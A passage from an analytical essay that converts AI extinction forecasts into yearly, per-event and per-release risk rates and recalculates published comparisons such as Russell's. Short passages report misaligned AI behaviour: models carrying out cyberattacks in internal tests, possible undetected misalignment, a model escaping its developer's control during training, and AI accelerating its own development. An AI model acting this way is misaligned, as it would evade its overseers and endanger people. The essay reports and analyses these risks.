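Small values of p get the most weight, and a larger b concentrates the belief nearer zero. The average value of p, which is the chance of a disaster in the first year, is 1/(b + 1).

For any given p, the chance of getting through n years is (1 − p)^n. Multiplying this by the weight on each p and adding up over all possible values gives a simple result:

chance of no disaster in n years = b / (b + n)

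In the running example, the chance of no disaster in ten years is 90%. Setting b/(b + 10) equal to 0.9 gives b = 90. The chance of a disaster in the first year is then 1/91, or 1.10%. After nine years without a disaster, the chance in the tenth is 1/100, or 1%. The constant-rate answer, 1.05%, is between the two.

In the other direction, a yearly chance of 1% means that 1/(b + 1) = 0.01, so b = 99. The chance of no disaster in a century is then 99/199, so the chance of a disaster is about 50%, compared with 63% at a constant rate.

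The table does both calculations for several forecasts.

| Forecast | First year, constant rate | First year, unknown rate | Century, constant rate | Century, unknown rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in ten years | 1.05% | 1.10% | 65% | 53% |
| 25% in ten years | 2.8% | 3.2% | 94% | 77% |
| 17% in 100 years | 0.19% | 0.20% | 17% | 17% |
| 0.2% in one year | 0.20% | 0.20% | 18% | 17% |

Converting a long-period estimate into a yearly one gives nearly the same result whether or not the rate is known. Most comparisons between p(doom) and yearly limits convert in this direction, so the choice of method hardly affects them. Extending a short-period estimate to a century is more error-prone, especially when the total becomes large. Simpson's 0.2% in Aird's database gives almost the same result with either method, but a 25% chance in ten years becomes 77% or 94% over a century, depending on the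 method.

*Nuclear weapons*, a guide by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, converts eight forecasts of nuclear conflict into yearly chances and chances by 2100, assuming that each year's risk is independent. In a footnote, 80,000 Hours calls this "a decent but imperfect assumption" and says it may inflate the results from forecasts that cover short periods.

The highest result comes from a 2005 survey of experts on the chance of a nuclear attack between 2004 and 2014. The guide gives a yearly rate of 2.21%, which corresponds to about 20% over the ten years, and puts the chance of an attack by 2100 at 81.5%. If the rate is instead treated as unknown, 20% over ten years means that b = 40, and the chance of an attack over the same period to 2100, about 76 years, is about 65%.

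That calculation still leaves out what happened after the survey. By 2024, another 20 years had passed without a nuclear attack. Each year without an attack adds 1 to b in the Beta(1, b) model, so b would have grown from 40 to 60, and the chance of an attack in the following 76 years would be about 56%. All three calculations use the experts' original judgement.

### Risk per century and risk over all time

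The philosopher David Thorstad has found a related confusion in arguments about the value of preventing extinction. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, distinguishes period risk, such as the chance of extinction in one century, from cumulative risk, the chance that it happens at least once in a much longer time. The formula that connects them is the one for years and centuries again. Over N centuries,

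cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − risk per century)^N

Thorstad applies it to a claim that Bostrom made in 2013. Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any one time for another billion years, or about 10 million billion lives in total. He argued that reducing the risk of extinction by even a millionth of a percentage point would therefore be worth at least 100 million lives.

Thorstad points out that the argument works only if the reduction applies to the cumulative risk over the whole billion years. Humanity would then have at least a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving for 10 million centuries. At a constant rate, even that small chance requires a risk per century below about two in a million. (Thorstad gives 1.6 in a million, but the formula gives 1.8.) Many people who worry about extinction put the risk this century at 15% to 20%, about 100,000 times higher. Thorstad also doubts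 that anyone alive today can do much about the risks a million centuries from now.

A risk of 1.8 in a million per century is about one in 54 million per year. A species that exactly met HSE's lower boundary of one in a million per year would have an expected lifetime of a million years and practically no chance of lasting a billion. This is another reason to consider one in a million per year a lenient limit for extinction.

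But Thorstad's calculation assumes that the risk per century is constant and known, and the answer is very different if the rate is unknown. Someone who puts the risk this century at one in six but is unsure of the underlying rate could use a Beta(1, b) distribution for the risk per century, with b = 5. The chance of surviving 10 million centuries is then 5 in 10,000,005, or about one in two million, which is 50 times the chance in Thorstad's example. Nearly all of that chance comes from the possibility that the true risk per century is extremely low. Thorstad is right that the two kinds of risk need separate numbers, but the claim that long survival requires a risk of two in a million *this* century follows only if the rate is fixed.

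The Beta(1, b) model suits AI poorly because it treats every year without a catastrophe as a test of the same danger. This is roughly true of nuclear war, since large arsenals have existed throughout the years in question. It is much less true of superintelligence, which nobody has built yet. Ten more years without a superintelligence would give a forecaster very little evidence about whether the first one will kill everyone, yet the model would lower the yearly risk after each of those years.

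## Risks that attach to an event: superintelligence and model releases

If nearly all the danger from AI comes from the first superintelligence, an average yearly risk won't match the risk in any actual year. Suppose somebody is certain to build a superintelligence within ten years, that it has a 20% chance of killing everyone soon after its launch, and that no weaker AI could do so. The average risk over the ten years is about 2.2% a year, but the actual risk is practically zero in each year before the launch and 20% in the launch year. If people survive, the risk may be small from then on, because a superintelligence that shares their aims could stop anyone from building a dangerous one.

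This is the argument for treating AI as a step risk. The average is still a valid estimate for a forecaster who doesn't know when the launch will come. If the launch is equally likely in each of the ten years, the forecaster's risk for next year is about 2%. But that figure mostly reflects uncertainty about the date. If a company announced a launch for next month, the figure would rise to 20%, even though the machine would be no more dangerous than before.

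A yearly average also makes delay look more protective than it is. If governments postponed the launch from some time in the next ten years to some time in the next twenty, and nobody used the extra time to make the machine safer, the average would fall from 2.2% a year to 1.1%, but the chance of extinction would still be 20%. For a state risk such as nuclear war, ten more years would leave the yearly rate unchanged and increase the total risk.

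The argument is weaker if superintelligence arrives through a series of gradually stronger models, as Bostrom thinks it may, or if weaker AI could already help someone kill most of humanity. Part of the risk would then build up over time or with each new model.

### From a conditional estimate to an overall one

An estimate that assumes superintelligence needs one more number before anyone can turn it into a yearly rate, which is the chance that superintelligence arrives in the period:

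chance of doom in the period = chance that superintelligence arrives in it × chance of doom in the period if it does

For example, if the chance of doom given superintelligence is 20%, and superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, the chance of doom over those ten years is 10%, as in the running example. This averages 1.05% a year. Treating the 20% as an unconditional ten-year probability would give 2.2% a year, about twice as much.

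If AI could also cause doom without superintelligence, the total has to include that risk. A 1% chance of doom given that superintelligence doesn't arrive would add half a percentage point, bringing the total to 10.5%.

The result depends as much on the forecast of timing as on the estimate of danger. All the rows below assume the same 20%.

| Chance of superintelligence within ten years | Overall chance of doom | Average per year |
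|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 10% | 1.05% |
| 90% | 18% | 2.0% |

Forecasts of timing are not very stable. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, one wording of the question implied an even chance of machines that outperform people at every task within 34 years, and the other implied an even chance within 17. At a constant rate, the chance of such machines in the first ten years would be 18% or 33%. If they count as superintelligence, the same 20% estimate gives an overall risk of 3.7% or 6.7% over those ten years.

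The catastrophe may also come years after the event. Paul Christiano's 20% chance that most humans die covers the ten years after somebody builds powerful AI. Suppose that such AI has a 50% chance of arriving in the next ten years, with each year equally likely, and that the deaths are equally likely to come at any time in the ten years after it arrives. Multiplying 50% by 20% gives a 10% chance that the AI arrives this decade and most humans die within ten years of its arrival. If it arrives in year eight, only two of those ten years fall within the first decade. On average half of them do, so the chance that most humans die by the end of the first decade is 5%, and the other 5 percentage points fall in the following decade.

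A regulator who compares risks by calendar year would use the 5%. A government deciding whether to allow the AI at all should use the full 10%, because allowing it this decade would cause the later deaths too.

### Yudkowsky's objections and "present techniques"

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is one of the best-known people to argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. He still wants people to stop exchanging p(doom) figures. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a forum post that reproduces his reasons, lists five:

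- The useful quantity is "action-conditional doom", the probability of doom if people take some particular course of action.
- People who give the same number may have very different ideas of how the world works.
- The numbers are rough, and forcing intuitions into them may distort a person's thinking.
- Most people have no training in giving calibrated probabilities.
- The number works socially like an astrological sign, which makes it harder to think about the underlying questions.

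Only the first objection is about what the number includes, and it can be answered with a conditional estimate. MIRI gives one itself in *The Problem*, which puts the chance of extinction at upward of 90% "in the absence of an aggressive near-term policy response". A reader who thinks there is an even chance of such a response, and that it would cut the risk to 10%, would get about 50% overall. This estimate doesn't cover a stated period, so it still can't be converted into a yearly rate.

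The forum post suggests giving two probabilities, one for doom overall and one for doom if someone builds superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques. A commenter replied that the techniques will have changed by the time anyone builds superintelligence. The conditional probability could therefore greatly overstate the risk, and people would quote it as a forecast anyway.

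The overstatement could be large. Suppose the risk is 80% with present techniques and 20% with whatever replaces them, and there is a 10% chance that builders still use the present ones. The overall risk, given superintelligence, is then 26%. The condition also goes out of date, since "present techniques" meant something different in 2023 than in 2026. But the 80% may be the relevant number for a company about to start a large training run with its current methods.

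Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. One commenter asked whether "prevent" meant reducing the probability to 50%, 10%, 1% or zero. Another participant suggested keeping the risk from AI no higher than the background risk of nuclear war.

That answer again requires a yearly rate, because nuclear war is a state risk, and it also requires a definition of the event. The expert survey that 80,000 Hours converted gives about 2.2% a year for a nuclear attack. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) cites an estimate of 1 in 2 million a year for a nuclear war that kills everyone or permanently ruins civilisation. The proposed standard therefore differs by a factor of about 44,000 depending on which of these events it refers to.

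Yearly figures are still useful to regulators, who need a common unit to budget the total risk that people face from reactors, chemical works and AI together. A step risk can enter such a budget as a single amount. HSE's upper boundary for the public is 1 in 10,000 a year, or about 1 in 1,000 over ten years, so the launch of a superintelligence would fit within ten years' allowance only if its risk were no more than about 1 in 1,000. A launch with a 20% chance of killing everyone would use up more than 2,000 years of the allowance at once.

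The regulator could also record the two factors separately, as engineers do for emergency valves: the yearly chance that somebody builds a superintelligence, and the chance of doom if they do. A delay would then lower only the first number, and safety research would lower the second.

### A study that calculates the risk three ways

Freitas-Groff's study is unusual because it calculates the chance of extinction from superhuman AGI per event as well as over fixed periods. Freitas-Groff finds groups of past events that resemble the arrival of superhuman AGI, called reference classes, and counts how often those events ended in disaster. The study gives the chance of extinction within ten years of the invention of superhuman AGI, within fifty years, and at any time.

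The table gives weighted arithmetic means for each class. Freitas-Groff chose the weights by judgement, giving the most weight to new species and the second most to known extinction threats.

| Reference class | Ten years | Fifty years | Per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species much more capable than those already present | 1.6% | 6.7% | 8.9% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0.001% | 0.005% | 0.12% |
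| Earlier inventions that might have seemed threatening | 3.6% | 3.9% | none |
| AI systems to date | 0.014% | 0.07% | 0.0001% |
| Serious defects in products | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| All classes, arithmetic mean | 1.0% | 3.8% | 5.0% |
| All classes, geometric mean | 0.007% | 0.03% | 0.13% |

The risk per event is nearly five times the ten-year risk by the arithmetic mean, and 18 times by the geometric mean. Someone who divided the per-event risk by ten to get a yearly rate would therefore overstate the rate implied by the study's own ten-year figure by the same factor.

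The choice of mean matters even more. The arithmetic mean for ten years is almost 150 times the geometric mean. Freitas-Groff calculates the geometric mean by multiplying odds instead of adding probabilities, which gives very low estimates much more influence.

Two of the known threats swap rank depending on whether risk is measured per attack or per year. Using a curve fitted to past attacks, the study puts the chance that a biological attack kills eight billion people at about 1 in 11,500 for a wartime attack and 1 in 89,000 for a terrorist one. Per attack, war is about eight times as dangerous. But Freitas-Groff counts only six wartime attacks in 200 years, compared with about one terrorist attack a year. The yearly risk is therefore about 1 in 380,000 from war and 1 in 89,000 from terrorism, which makes terrorism about four times as dangerous per year.

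Humans wiped out about two thirds of the genera of very large animals, but over tens of thousands of years. To convert this into a ten-year figure for new species, Freitas-Groff assumed that the risk depends on how much computation a species or machine has done. The study gives a 24.7% chance that AI would do as much computation within ten years as all human brains had done by the time of those extinctions. Multiplying 67% by 24.7% gives 16.5%, the highest ten-year figure in the new-species class. The class average is 1.6%, partly because Freitas-Groff also counts great apes and other primates that caused no extinctions, and partly because the study gives half the weight to the assumption that AI would act no faster than a biological species.

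The row for AI systems to date makes no sense as it stands, because the ten-year risk is over 100 times the risk per event. Freitas-Groff calls this "basically a fluke of distributional fit" and considers the class uninformative about extinction. None of the curves fitted to deaths from AI incidents passed a statistical test.

That class does show how much the exposure unit matters. The study used companies, patents and journal articles as alternative units for counting AI systems. About 0.03% of AI companies founded since 1982 had a "critical" incident, meaning one that killed or nearly killed many people or caused serious disruption at a national or global scale. Among major AI companies, the share was 11%, over 300 times as high. If all the major companies' histories were rerun independently, the chance of at least one critical incident would be 65%.

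Freitas-Groff's extinction figures all cover the ten or fifty years after the invention of superhuman AGI, so they assume that it has been invented. The study's summary nevertheless presents the fifty-year range, about 0.03% to 4%, as the chance of extinction by 2070. In 2023, that was right only if the invention was imminent. If the chance of superhuman AGI by 2070 were 50%, the range would be at most half as high. Freitas-Groff describes the work as a rough, non-academic exercise, and the figures are better evidence of how the units differ than of the risk itself.

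### Risk per model release

If AI arrives through many models instead of one launch, a natural exposure unit is the release. Suppose the running example's 10% over ten years comes from 200 releases that are equally and independently dangerous. The risk per release is

1 − 0.9^(1/200) = 0.053%

Now suppose that only ten of the 200 releases are dangerous, because only those ten give AI a major new ability. The risk is about 1.05% for each of those ten and zero for the other 190. A regulator who applied the average to every release would understate the risk of the dangerous ones by a factor of 20 and would spend most of the effort on models that can't cause a catastrophe.

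A fixed limit per release doesn't cap the number of releases, and the US limit per space launch has the same weakness. Anthropic introduced at least five models between February and September 2026: Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. This counts only models that appear in Anthropic's risk assessments, in news coverage of those assessments or in AIRO. That is seven or eight models a year, and four developers at the same pace would produce about 30.

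The table shows what happens if a regulator allows each release a 0.01% chance of causing extinction. The last column gives the limit per release that would keep the total risk at 0.01% a year.

| Releases per year | Yearly risk if each is at the 0.01% limit | Limit per release for a total of 1 in 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 8 (one developer at Anthropic's pace) | 0.08% | 1 in 80,000 |
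| 30 (four developers) | 0.3% | 1 in 300,000 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1 in a million |

If every company obeyed the limit, an industry making 100 releases a year would still reach the yearly risk of the running example. Companies would also have an incentive to split one large upgrade into five small ones, because they would get five allowances instead of one.

These calculations assume that the releases are independent, but developers often train successive models in similar ways. If 200 releases each had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total chance would be 87%. If they instead shared a single flaw with a 1% chance of causing one, the total would be 1%. Nearly all of that risk would come with the first release, because surviving it would show that the flaw was harmless.

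Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies partly on this kind of similarity. It argues that experience with earlier models makes undetected, severe and pervasive misalignment unlikely in newer ones. That is reasonable if a flaw would have the same effects in every model. But a flaw could stay harmless until a model became capable enough to act on it, in which case a hundred safe releases would be weak evidence about the next, more capable model. Anthropic lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its assessment.

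The risk from a model can also change after its release. Ziosi and colleagues point out that what a frontier system can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. A model that was safe at release could become dangerous months later because somebody built a better tool for it.

### Risk before release and the risk that one model adds

A per-release limit doesn't count risks from a model that a company uses internally until the company releases it. Anthropic disclosed one such model, Model 2, in its August report. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic's staff use it heavily to write software and generate training data, among other tasks. Three Anthropic models, one of them unreleased, had also carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

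In the report, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from misalignment less likely when a model is used outside the company than when it is used inside. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, similarly focuses on AI agents inside four developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For misalignment risk from internal use, a rate per month of use would make more sense than a rate per release. For the risk that a customer uses a model to make a biological weapon, release remains the natural starting point.

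Training can be dangerous too, if a model escapes the company's control before anyone decides whether to use it. A risk limit that covered training, internal use and release would need a separate allowance for each, or one allowance for a model's whole life.

The risks that individual models add also may not sum to the total risk. Suppose five companies release equally capable models in the same month, any one of which would be enough for a terrorist to build a weapon, and the total risk is 1%. Each company can truthfully say that its own model adds no risk, because the terrorist could use one of the other four, so the five added risks sum to zero.

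Koessler and colleagues' limits on added risk suit a company deciding about one model, but a p(doom) is normally a total across all models. Dividing a total of 10% by 200 releases assigns each release an equal share of 0.05 percentage points. Cancelling one release could reduce the total by almost nothing, or by much more than that share if the model would have been the first with a dangerous ability.

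### Anthropic's "low" risk

Anthropic, a leading developer, rates catastrophic risk in words in its risk reports. In February 2026, it gave a rating of "very low" to the risk that a model would misuse its access to an organisation's systems or decisions. In a later risk assessment of a single model, apparently from April, it rated the overall risk as very low, but higher than for earlier models. In August, it raised the misalignment rating to "low", and SiliconANGLE reports that recent cybersecurity incidents were the reason.

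The risk therefore rose, in Anthropic's view, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it doubled or grew a hundredfold. Because Anthropic states likelihoods in words, outsiders also can't check how the parts of its argument combine. Anthropic considers severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed "very unlikely", and says that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. If "somewhat likely" means 60% and "very unlikely" means 1%, the chance of such misalignment without successful mitigation is 0.4%. If "very unlikely" means 0.01%, the chance is 0.004%.

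In October, METR published its assessment of the August misalignment rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

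If the risk is low because the models have limited capabilities, the rating could become outdated as soon as a stronger model is in use. Anthropic assessed its models as of 15 July 2026. That date specifies which models the rating covers, but not the period over which the chance of harm is "low". The rating could refer to the chance of a catastrophe before the next report, which SiliconANGLE says should come within three to six months, or to the chance that these models ever cause one.

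A separate part of the August report covers the risk that AI speeds up its own development. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support a "very low" rating for this risk. Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a warning sign. In the August report, it said AI had not yet caused such a doubling, but it was less confident in this assessment. METR, which had access to extensive non-public data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

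Anthropic specifies some of what a conversion needs. The main models covered are Mythos 5 and Model 2, and the misalignment rating includes both internal and external use and takes existing safeguards into account. Anthropic does not give a numerical probability, a reference period or a rate of exposure, such as per model or per month of use. METR's frontier report assessed companies from 16 February to 16 March 2026, but a probability would not necessarily cover the same period.

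A statement like this one, with an invented number, could be converted into a yearly rate: "The chance that Model 2 causes more than a million deaths in the next six months, with current safeguards, is below 1 in 10,000." The rate for that model would be at most about 1 in 5,000 per year. A regulator could add it to the rates for other models and compare the total with a limit.

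## Published comparisons, recalculated

In pre-trial testimony on 2 December 2025, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI, compared experts' estimates of extinction risk with a yearly limit. He was testifying in Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change into a for-profit company. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes him as saying that the risk people would accept is "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". He set this against a 25% estimate, which he attributed to the economist Daron Acemoglu, and added that Hinton, Bengio, Amodei and the heads of Google and Google DeepMind were all in the same range.

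Russell told the court that nothing these people had said gave any reason to think the risk was close to the limit. That argument doesn't depend on an exact multiple, but Russell gave one in a newspaper interview that month, and the same numbers can easily produce a very different one.

### Where one in 100 million comes from

One of Russell's two justifications for the limit, given in the testimony, is that the risk from AI should be no worse than the background risk from asteroids and similar hazards. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs struck about 66 million years ago, and one such impact in that time suggests a yearly chance of very roughly one in 100 million.

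The other justification starts from nuclear power. Whitworth's *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* reports Russell's reasoning that if an acceptable chance of a meltdown is one in 10 million per year, an acceptable chance of extinction has to be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He made the limit 10 to 100 times stricter because extinction is worse than a meltdown.

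Both steps of the nuclear argument are imprecise. Britain's nuclear inspectors would stop pressing a site for improvements once the risk of an accident that could kill 100 people fell to one in 10 million per year. The US limit for damage to a reactor core is one in 10,000 per year, 1,000 times more lenient. Russell's method would give an extinction limit between one in 100,000 and one in a million per year if it started from the US figure.

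The second step errs in the opposite direction. Extinction would kill eight billion people, so a limit 100 times stricter than the one for a meltdown would be proportionate only if a meltdown killed 80 million. The meltdown limit also applies to a single reactor, whereas Russell's extinction limit has to cover all AI development at once. More than 400 reactors operate worldwide, so if each were at the limit of one in 10 million a year, the worldwide risk of a meltdown would be about one in 25,000 a year.

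The asteroid argument is better because it compares two extinction risks, both for the whole world. It still depends on the judgement that people should accept as much risk from a technology as they already face from nature.

### How far over the limit

Dividing 25% by one in 100 million per year gives 25 million years rather than a ratio, so the table uses yearly rates. It treats the 25% as a probability of extinction, although none of the people quoted said what period it covers.

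| If 25% covers | Yearly rate | Multiple of one in 100 million | Multiple of one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | about 2.9% | about 2.9 million | about 29 million |
| 30 years | about 0.96% | about 960,000 | about 9.6 million |
| 100 years | about 0.29% | about 290,000 | about 2.9 million |

In the interview, Russell said that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". He didn't explain the calculation, but he can't have divided the raw probabilities by the limit of one in 100 million, because even 10% would have given 10 million. His range fits yearly rates well. A 10% risk over a century gives a yearly rate about 105,000 times the limit, and a 25% risk over 30 years gives one about 960,000 times the limit.

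Alternatively, Russell may have had a single yearly risk of 0.1% in mind, which is 100,000 times the looser of his two limits and a million times the stricter one. Either way, a reader who checked his claim by dividing 25% by the limit would wrongly conclude that he had understated the excess at least 25-fold.

In January 2026, Russell told the German business newspaper Handelsblatt (2026) that AI companies put the chance of human extinction at 10%, 20%, 25% or sometimes 50% if they succeed in building AGI. He also put the chance that the necessary breakthroughs come before the AI investment bubble bursts at about 25%. Multiplying that by a 25% risk of extinction gives an overall risk of about 6%. If the 6% covers ten years, it averages 0.65% a year, or about 650,000 times the limit. This leaves out any AGI that arrives after a crash, which Russell expects to happen eventually.

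Russell also told Handelsblatt that the acceptable level of extinction risk would probably be "zero". A risk estimate can't be expressed as a multiple of zero, and the risk from asteroids alone would exceed that limit. He may have meant a very small number.

The following month, he accused governments of letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (quoted in Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). With one bullet in six chambers, Russian roulette carries a 17% risk per trigger pull, about the middle of the range that Russell usually cites. That figure could apply to a single launch of a superintelligence, but converting it to a yearly risk requires knowing how often companies make such launches.

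Russell's conclusion still holds after all these corrections. A 25% risk would meet a limit of one in 100 million per year only if it were spread over about 29 million years. Even with the lenient US core-damage figure as a starting point, a 25% risk over a century would be at least 290 times too high.

### From "the next decade" to "by 2030"

Hubinger's estimate of over 10% is one of the few with a clear time period, and some writers changed the period within days. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes him as saying "within the next decade", but a few lines later gives the estimate as a more than 10% chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. Five days later, The Irish Times used the same date in the headline of an opinion column about whether to pay into a pension, *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026).

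The mistake is easy to make because "decade" can mean the next ten years or the 2020s. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation Hubinger was responding to, had also spoken of the end of the decade. *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026) uses the phrase "within the decade", which could mean either. Tom's Hardware kept the ten-year period in its headline.

| Version | Time from September 2026 | Average risk per year |
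|---|---|---|
| Within the next decade | 10 years | about 1.05% |
| By the end of 2030 | 4.3 years | about 2.4% |
| By the start of 2030 | 3.3 years | about 3.2% |

The new date therefore multiplies the yearly rate by two to three. At a constant rate, Hubinger's actual estimate implies a risk of about 4.4% by the end of 2030. That leaves a nearly 96% chance that humans still exist by then, rather than the almost 90% given by the Irish Times. The chance is higher if most of the danger comes later in the ten years.

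This difference hardly matters against a limit of one in a million per year, since a risk 24,000 times too high is no more acceptable than one 10,000 times too high. It matters more for judging Hubinger's forecast. If people are still alive in January 2031, anyone who remembers the headline will think the forecast period has ended, although it will have more than five years left.

Shendruk's main argument is that p(doom) is "a hunch with a percent sign", not based on data. A wrong date doesn't weaken that argument, but a hunch still applies to a specific period if the person who had it stated one.

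### What became of Amodei's 25%

Amodei gave no time period for his estimate, and others have repeated it as the probability of an increasingly specific event. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists his earlier range of 10% to 25% among experts' estimates of human extinction through loss of control of superintelligence. It notes that the range includes intentional misuse, and quotes him more fully in a footnote. Amodei was adding together the risk that something goes wrong with the model and the risk that something goes wrong with "people, organizations, nation states". He was also describing a civilisation-scale catastrophe, which some or most people might survive.

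| Version | Event | Reference period | Conditioning event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2023 | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, from the model or from people | None | None |
| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None | None |
| *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* | Extinction through loss of control | None | None |
| Whitworth | "Catastrophic harm to humanity" | None | None |
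| FRI, when it launched AIRO | Extinction | Next few decades | None |

Whitworth's version is the closest to Amodei's original statement. Shendruk also lists his 10% to 25% in a table of p(doom) figures, after defining p(doom) as the probability of extinction. A reader could calculate a yearly rate only from FRI's version, but Amodei's quoted words include neither the period nor the event that FRI specifies.

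In the XPT, forecasters thought an AI catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 was about four to six times as likely as extinction by AI. If the same ratio applied to Amodei's 25%, his probability of extinction would be roughly 4.5% to 6%. Over 30 years, that averages 0.15% to 0.2% a year.

Russell's comparison uses estimates like this one, so the multiple for Amodei would fall from 960,000 to between about 150,000 and 200,000. The risk would still exceed Russell's limit. Even a 1% chance of extinction over a century would be about 10,000 times that limit.

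### Comparisons with an aeroplane

Axios explained Hubinger's estimate by asking readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that there is a one-in-ten chance that "the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe", and that Boeing doesn't know how to make it safe.

The 10% applies to a whole generation of aircraft, but the comparison is alarming because it puts the reader on a plane about to take off. Suppose the generation consists of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. At the Concorde officials' starting rate of one severe accident per million flight-hours, they would have about three a year. If they instead had a 10% chance of even one such accident in ten years, they would be nearly 300 times safer. The official's warning is frightening only if "catastrophe" means something far worse than a crash, and Axios doesn't specify what.

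*Would You Board a Plane With a 10% Chance of Crashing?* (BrooklynDad_Defiant!, 2026) removes this ambiguity by specifying a single flight, and compares the risk with Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20%. For one passenger, this comparison is better than it may seem, because boarding the plane carries the same 10% chance of death as ten years in the running example, assuming that nobody survives a crash.

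The risk per hour is very different, though. If the flight lasts three hours, its risk is about 3.5% per hour. Ten years contain about 88,000 hours, so the running example, a 10% risk of extinction over ten years, averages 1.2 in a million per hour. That is close to the Concorde officials' figure for severe accidents. The running example is therefore about as dangerous per hour as flying on a 1960s airliner, if every severe accident killed everyone on board.

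The aeroplane comparison also understates the scale of the disaster. A 10% chance of losing 200 passengers is 20 expected deaths, while a 10% chance of losing eight billion people is 800 million. Unlike people facing an AI catastrophe, passengers can choose not to fly. Russell's version in the Whitworth interview avoids both problems, because the whole world boards a plane that takes off and never lands. But a flight that never ends has no reference period. Russell says the plane must work perfectly forever, which rules out any yearly rate above zero.

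People who compare a 10% p(doom) with a 10% chance of a plane crash are right that almost nobody would accept such a risk from an airline. Calculated correctly, though, the risk per hour from AI is much lower than in that comparison, and the loss is much greater.

### One person's risk when everyone dies

A 1% yearly chance that AI kills everyone is also a 1% yearly chance of death for each person, so limits on individual risk, which concern the death of one person, are also relevant to extinction.

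That risk is about ten times HSE's upper limit for workers (1 in 1,000 a year) and 130 times the death rate in British farming, forestry and related work in 1999–2000. It would roughly double a person's average yearly risk of death from all causes. For a young adult, whose other risks are much smaller than the lifetime average, it would be by far the most likely cause of death.

For most people, HSE's limit for the public is a fairer comparison than its limit for workers. Workers are paid to take dangerous jobs and can usually leave them, but nobody can opt out of the risk that AI might kill everyone. The 1% is 100 times the public limit.

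Individual risk limits do not account for how many people die together. They can show that a risk of extinction is too high, since a risk that is unacceptable for one person is no more acceptable when it threatens everyone, but they cannot show that it is low enough.

### Extinction and car crashes

*Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016), a Global Challenges Foundation report on dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI, made a widely repeated comparison that used individual risk correctly but started from a number that wasn't an estimate. It said that the Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change, had suggested a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year. If this was correct, a typical person was over five times more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash.

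The arithmetic comparing extinction risk with car crash risk is correct. *Don't Worry About Car Crashes* (Geier, 2016) gives an American's chance of dying in a crash as 1 in 9,395 a year, or 1 in 120 over a lifetime. An extinction risk of 0.1% a year is about 9.4 times the annual crash risk, and both are risks per person.

The problem was the 0.1% a year, which Stern assumed when deciding how much weight an economic model should give to people in the distant future. He counted their welfare almost as much as that of people alive today, but reduced it by 0.1% a year because there might be no people left by then. This would be a strange forecast, since at a constant 0.1% a year humanity would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving another 10,000 years.

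*Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), an essay on communicating risk, traces how the assumption came to be reported as fact. The report said in its main text that Stern "suggested" the figure, which was accurate but misleading, and then called it an "estimate" in a large pull-quote. The Atlantic built an article around the pull-quote and treated the claim as unconditional.

A critic on Tumblr pointed out the mistake, and the report's authors published a correction that linked to the criticism. The Atlantic changed its article too, but its correction note gave the assumption as a ".01 chance" per year, which is ten times too high, because 0.1% is .001.

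Cook (2016), in *The end is nigh!*, gives the same risk as 9.5% per century. The conversion is correct but the input is wrong, and Cook also reports the correction. Vice's *The Looming Extinction of Humankind, Explained* says the chance of dying in a crash is "at least 9.5 times lower" than the chance of dying in an extinction event. It omits the original comparison's condition, "if this estimate is correct".

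The essay gives a similar example from 2004. An economist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) put assumptions about a flu pandemic into a computer model, which estimated 2 million to 7.4 million deaths. Journalists reported the range as the CDC's prediction.

Whether the claim about car crashes is true depends on which actual forecast replaces Stern's assumption. The next table covers only extinction caused by AI, so the total risk of extinction would be higher in every row.

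| Forecast of AI-caused extinction | Average per year | Compared with 1 in 9,395 for a car crash |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: over 10% in ten years | at least 1.05% | about 100 times as likely |
| XPT AI experts: 3% by 2100 | about 0.039% | 3.7 times as likely |
| XPT superforecasters: 0.38% by 2100 | about 0.005% | about half as likely |

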